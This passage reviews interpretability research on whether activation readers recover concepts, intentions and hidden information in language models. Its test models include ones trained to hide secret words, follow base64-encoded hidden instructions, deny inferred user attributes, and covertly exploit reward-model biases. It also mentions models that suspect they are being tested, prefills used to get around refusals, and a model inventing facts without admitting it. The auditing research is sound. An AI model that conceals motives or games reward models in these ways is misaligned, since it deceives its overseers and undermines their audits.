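| An instruction in the prompt | The concept, and the sentence the model writes | Whether a reader has done more than find the word in the prompt |
| Training | A secret that no prompt mentions | Whether a given activation contains the secret, and whether the training left unusual traces |
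| A label on a text | The correct attribute, in an ordinary run | Whether the model infers the attribute, or only the reader does |

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey ran two experiments that connect implants with natural states. In one, he told a model to write a given sentence, and nothing else, while thinking about aquariums. He then measured the cosine similarity between the activation at each token of the sentence and the "aquariums" vector from his injected-thought experiment. He used vectors for other words, such as lagoons and telescopes, as a baseline.

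In Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity rose well above the baseline about two-thirds of the way through the model. The similarity was lower when he told the model not to think about aquariums, though for many words it still exceeded the baseline. Every model he tested showed this gap. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. Statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller gap or none, so a nearby "don't" can't explain the result.

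This is good evidence that a concept vector's direction also occurs in natural states. But the match covers only that direction, and the rest of an implanted activation could still be unlike any natural one. Cosine similarity doesn't show whether natural states ever extend as far along the vector as an implant does. Unlike a constant implant, the natural signal was uneven, with peaks at a few tokens and no obvious pattern.

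The prompt also contains the word "aquariums". Lindsey suggests that attention heads carry words from the prompt to later tokens by default, and that the instruction makes them carry this word more strongly. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected implants best, but older and weaker models typically showed this ability more strongly, with a larger gap between "think" and "don't think".

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that processes images as well as text. The model wrote a fixed sentence about a photo after an instruction to "imagine" a concept or "do not think about" it. At layers 37 to 61, its activations matched the concept more closely after "imagine" for 95–99% of concepts. For unrelated concepts, the share was 35–59%.

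### Whether the model meant to say "bread"

Lindsey's other experiment tests whether an implant can replace a natural state in a check the model already makes. A prefill is the beginning of a model's reply, written by the user. People use prefills to get around refusals, and Claude models often detect prefills and disclaim them.

Lindsey gave the model a sentence unrelated to bread, asked what word it brought to mind, and forced the answer "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or said it by accident. Normally the model apologized. When he implanted "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own. He tested 50 pairs of sentence and word, and compared them with runs that had no implant or an unrelated one. Implanting "bread" after the forced answer, at the tokens of the follow-up question, did not have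 a similar effect.

The timing suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier activations, and that an implant can be mistaken for an intention when it does. But Lindsey had no runs in which the model would have said "bread" anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how closely the implant resembles a real intention. The implant may also have made the sentence seem related to bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable answer whatever the model had planned. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, but this doesn't rule out a change in what the sentence suggested to it. He acknowledges that the model could be using any state between the raw words and a finished intention.

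This effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. The layer that worked best in the injected-thought experiment had no effect here. An implant's success in one task is therefore weak evidence that it resembles a natural state in another.

The result also doesn't hold for every model. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, the researchers forced a model's answer about the main object in an image, and implanting the forced word did not reliably make the model accept it. The model's judgments mostly followed whether the word matched the image. Models may also notice longer prefills by their style. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one model cited missing spaces after punctuation to justify its verdict. Lindsey's one-word prefills offer few such clues.

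### Replacing the vector with a real prompt

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, repeated the prefill test on Llama-3.1-70B, using activations from a real prompt instead of a concept vector. They paired an open request, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with a specific one about haggis. The model answered and then judged whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Before it gave its judgment, the researchers replaced the cached states of one request with those of the other.

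When they forced the answer to the open request to begin with "Haggis is", the model usually recognized the prefill. Across five topics, the probability of "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. After they patched in the states from the haggis request, that probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. In the reverse test, they let the model choose its own food and then patched in the states from the haggis request. The model wrongly reported a prefill for all eight topics they tried, though for some topics only at certain patching times.

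This edit is more natural than a concept vector, since a real prompt produced every state that G. and Lindsey copied. But it's less specific, because the copied states also encode the request. A model could detect the mismatch between "Describe haggis" and an answer about pizza without using any representation of an intention. Lindsey's implant added only the concept, but did so artificially. The agreement between the two experiments makes it more likely that such models compare a reply with their earlier states, but neither experiment isolates an intention.

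### Secret words and invented biographies

Training can give a model information that no prompt mentions, so a reader can't find it by text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- Twenty models each hint at a secret word but never say it.
- Other models answer as if the user were of a particular gender, and deny knowing it.
- A further model follows hidden instructions that arrive in base64, an encoding that disguises text as a string of letters and digits.

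The oracles were trained only on the original models' activations, so they couldn't have learned the secrets in training. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. For the hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The base64 test is less strict than the others because the prompt contains the instructions, which a reader could in principle decode.

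On one of the three tasks, the best method that used no activations did better than the oracle. In that method, the model continued a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". A test can therefore give good evidence that a reader uses the model's state without showing that researchers need the reader.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a person's name. The oracle's answers about the person's favorite food and other attributes were right about 14% of the time for the open models, up from about 5% without training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The trained open models themselves answered open-ended questions correctly more than 80% of the time. The oracle may have missed the facts, or the models may retrieve a favorite food only when asked about it, in which case the activations at the name never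 contained it. An implant removes this uncertainty because the researcher knows the vector is in the activation.

In another test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's activation on the same prompt. Such a difference resembles a bare concept vector, and the oracle had not been trained on any. Its answers still helped an auditing agent identify what the model had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice.

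Such tests may be easier than they seem, because training can leave traces that are easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a single subject leaves traces even in activations on unrelated text. Across 33 models, an AI agent could use these traces to work out what the training was for. Mixing in unrelated data weakens the traces, so they may be weaker in the secret-word and gender models, whose training data was 90% ordinary chats.

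*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that readers' success depends strongly on how researchers trained the test model, for example on chats that demonstrate a behavior or on documents that describe it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking whether a test model's activations look natural, which earlier studies rarely did. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights without directly editing its activations, but the new weights may still produce states that ordinary training never would.

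### A model trained to please its grader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score replies during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent investigated the model with various tools. The agent succeeded if it found that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models.

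Agents with an NLA could find this motive without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general data as the NLA revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the motive. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of these habits. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, the search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

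However, the NLA may not have gotten the motive from the activations. It began as a copy of the trained model, so its weights contained what the model had learned about the Oxford study. An activation about a chocolate recipe might have been enough for it to mention the study. This may not matter for an audit, which aims to find the motive by any means. But this is a weaker test of faithfulness than the secret-word test, in which the oracle had no knowledge of the secret. Running the same NLA on activations from the original Haiku 3.5 would help to settle the question. If it still mentioned reward-model biases, the knowledge would be coming from the NLA.

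Tests on behavior that arose by accident avoid the problem of artificial training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This single case does not give a success rate, but the researchers confirmed it independently of the NLA.

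### What Qwen infers about a writer

Models also infer attributes of a text or its author that nobody trained them to report. Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on three such attributes: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of a person writing in English. They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer.

They also checked whether Qwen3-8B, the model under study, could give the answer from the text alone. They asked it about each attribute in 32 wordings, once with the text and once with only the NLA's descriptions of activations at four to eight places in the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. This tests the reader better than the questions about currencies and athletes, which a model could answer equally well from the text.

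But the check doesn't show that the text lacks the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with the descriptions. The NLA was also first trained on example descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model that had read the texts. It could have learned from these examples to put such attributes into words. A fairer comparison would train Qwen on the same examples with the text as input. If Qwen then did as well as the NLA, the advantage would come from the training rather than from access to activations.

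Bazzani and Mossing also tested for an effect that the text doesn't reveal. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer, then one in which it marked a wrong answer. The hint had misled Qwen if it chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the mark, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. A judge then had to decide which case applied, using the NLA's description of the activation at the last square. A description that only quotes the prompt isn't enough for this, because the correct label depends on how Qwen would have answered without the mark.

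### Whether better reconstruction reveals hidden behavior

Dingeto notes that people still judge NLAs mainly by reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several tests over 500 training steps, averaged across 12 training runs. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps, then diverged while reconstruction kept improving.

| What the description has to reveal | How researchers know the answer | Score after step 100 |
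|---|---|---|
| An implanted concept | They added it | Mostly kept rising |
| A secret word | Someone trained the model on it | Mostly kept rising |
| Whether a hint misled the model | They removed the hint and asked again | Flat |
| A blogger's age group | The author's age is on record | Flat |
| When someone wrote a book | The date is on record | Fell |

Better reconstruction was therefore associated with finding secret words, but not with finding every kind of hidden information. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, mentions of the hidden motive also generally increased during NLA training, with an unexplained spike about halfway through. Whether an NLA mentioned the motive depended heavily on the layer it read. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never the motive. The NLA that did mention it read a layer just before the middle, where earlier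 research had found a related feature.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information is missing from the activations, while other information is present but contributes little to reconstruction. In a separate experiment, they trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A reconstructor can therefore score well with little information about a hidden behavior.

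### Where implants and natural states agree

In the table above, the scores for implants and secret words followed a similar pattern and depended on the layer in a similar way. For six of the twenty secret-word models, the NLA found the word more reliably in an early layer than in the layer it was trained on. With an implant, such a result could be due to where the researchers added the vector. That can't explain the secret-word result, because nobody added anything to those models' activations.

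Steering and rewritten prompts also gave consistent evidence on whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects a test. Steering the model toward or away from the idea of a test moved the NLA's descriptions in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, without steering the model. Mentions of testing fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

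Rewriting the prompt changes the text, so a reader that recovered only the text might also mention tests less often. Steering avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged, but the reader may detect the added vector. Rewriting adds no vector, so the two results together are harder to explain unless the descriptions depend partly on what the model represents about being tested.

An implant applied at every token can't show which tokens carry the information in a natural state. In the secret-word models, the NLA mentioned the word far more often at the start of the reply than anywhere else. Bazzani and Mossing also had Qwen attempt tasks with a broken tool, and kept cases in which it invented the missing fact without admitting it. Signs of the invention were about equally common throughout the invented passage. Averaging activations over more tokens made the secret word harder to find,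 but made the invention easier to find until the averaging window was longer than the passage.

Implants can also lead to the wrong conclusion about a change to a reader. Rewarding Bazzani and Mossing's NLA for true claims lowered its implant score but did not make it meaningfully worse on the other tests.

Models fail to report some natural information, just as they fail to report some implants. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes on the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Simple word statistics also separated the texts, so the probes may have detected style rather than a judgment about authorship. But the gap between probes and answers also appeared for the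 truth of negated statements, which probes identified almost perfectly while several base models answered poorly. Post-training fixed the answers about negated statements but made the answers about authorship worse on average.

Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages. Ferrara found that a model trained to report some implanted vectors misreported implanted sadness as "pain". In both cases, training a model to report one kind of state made its reports about another kind misleading.
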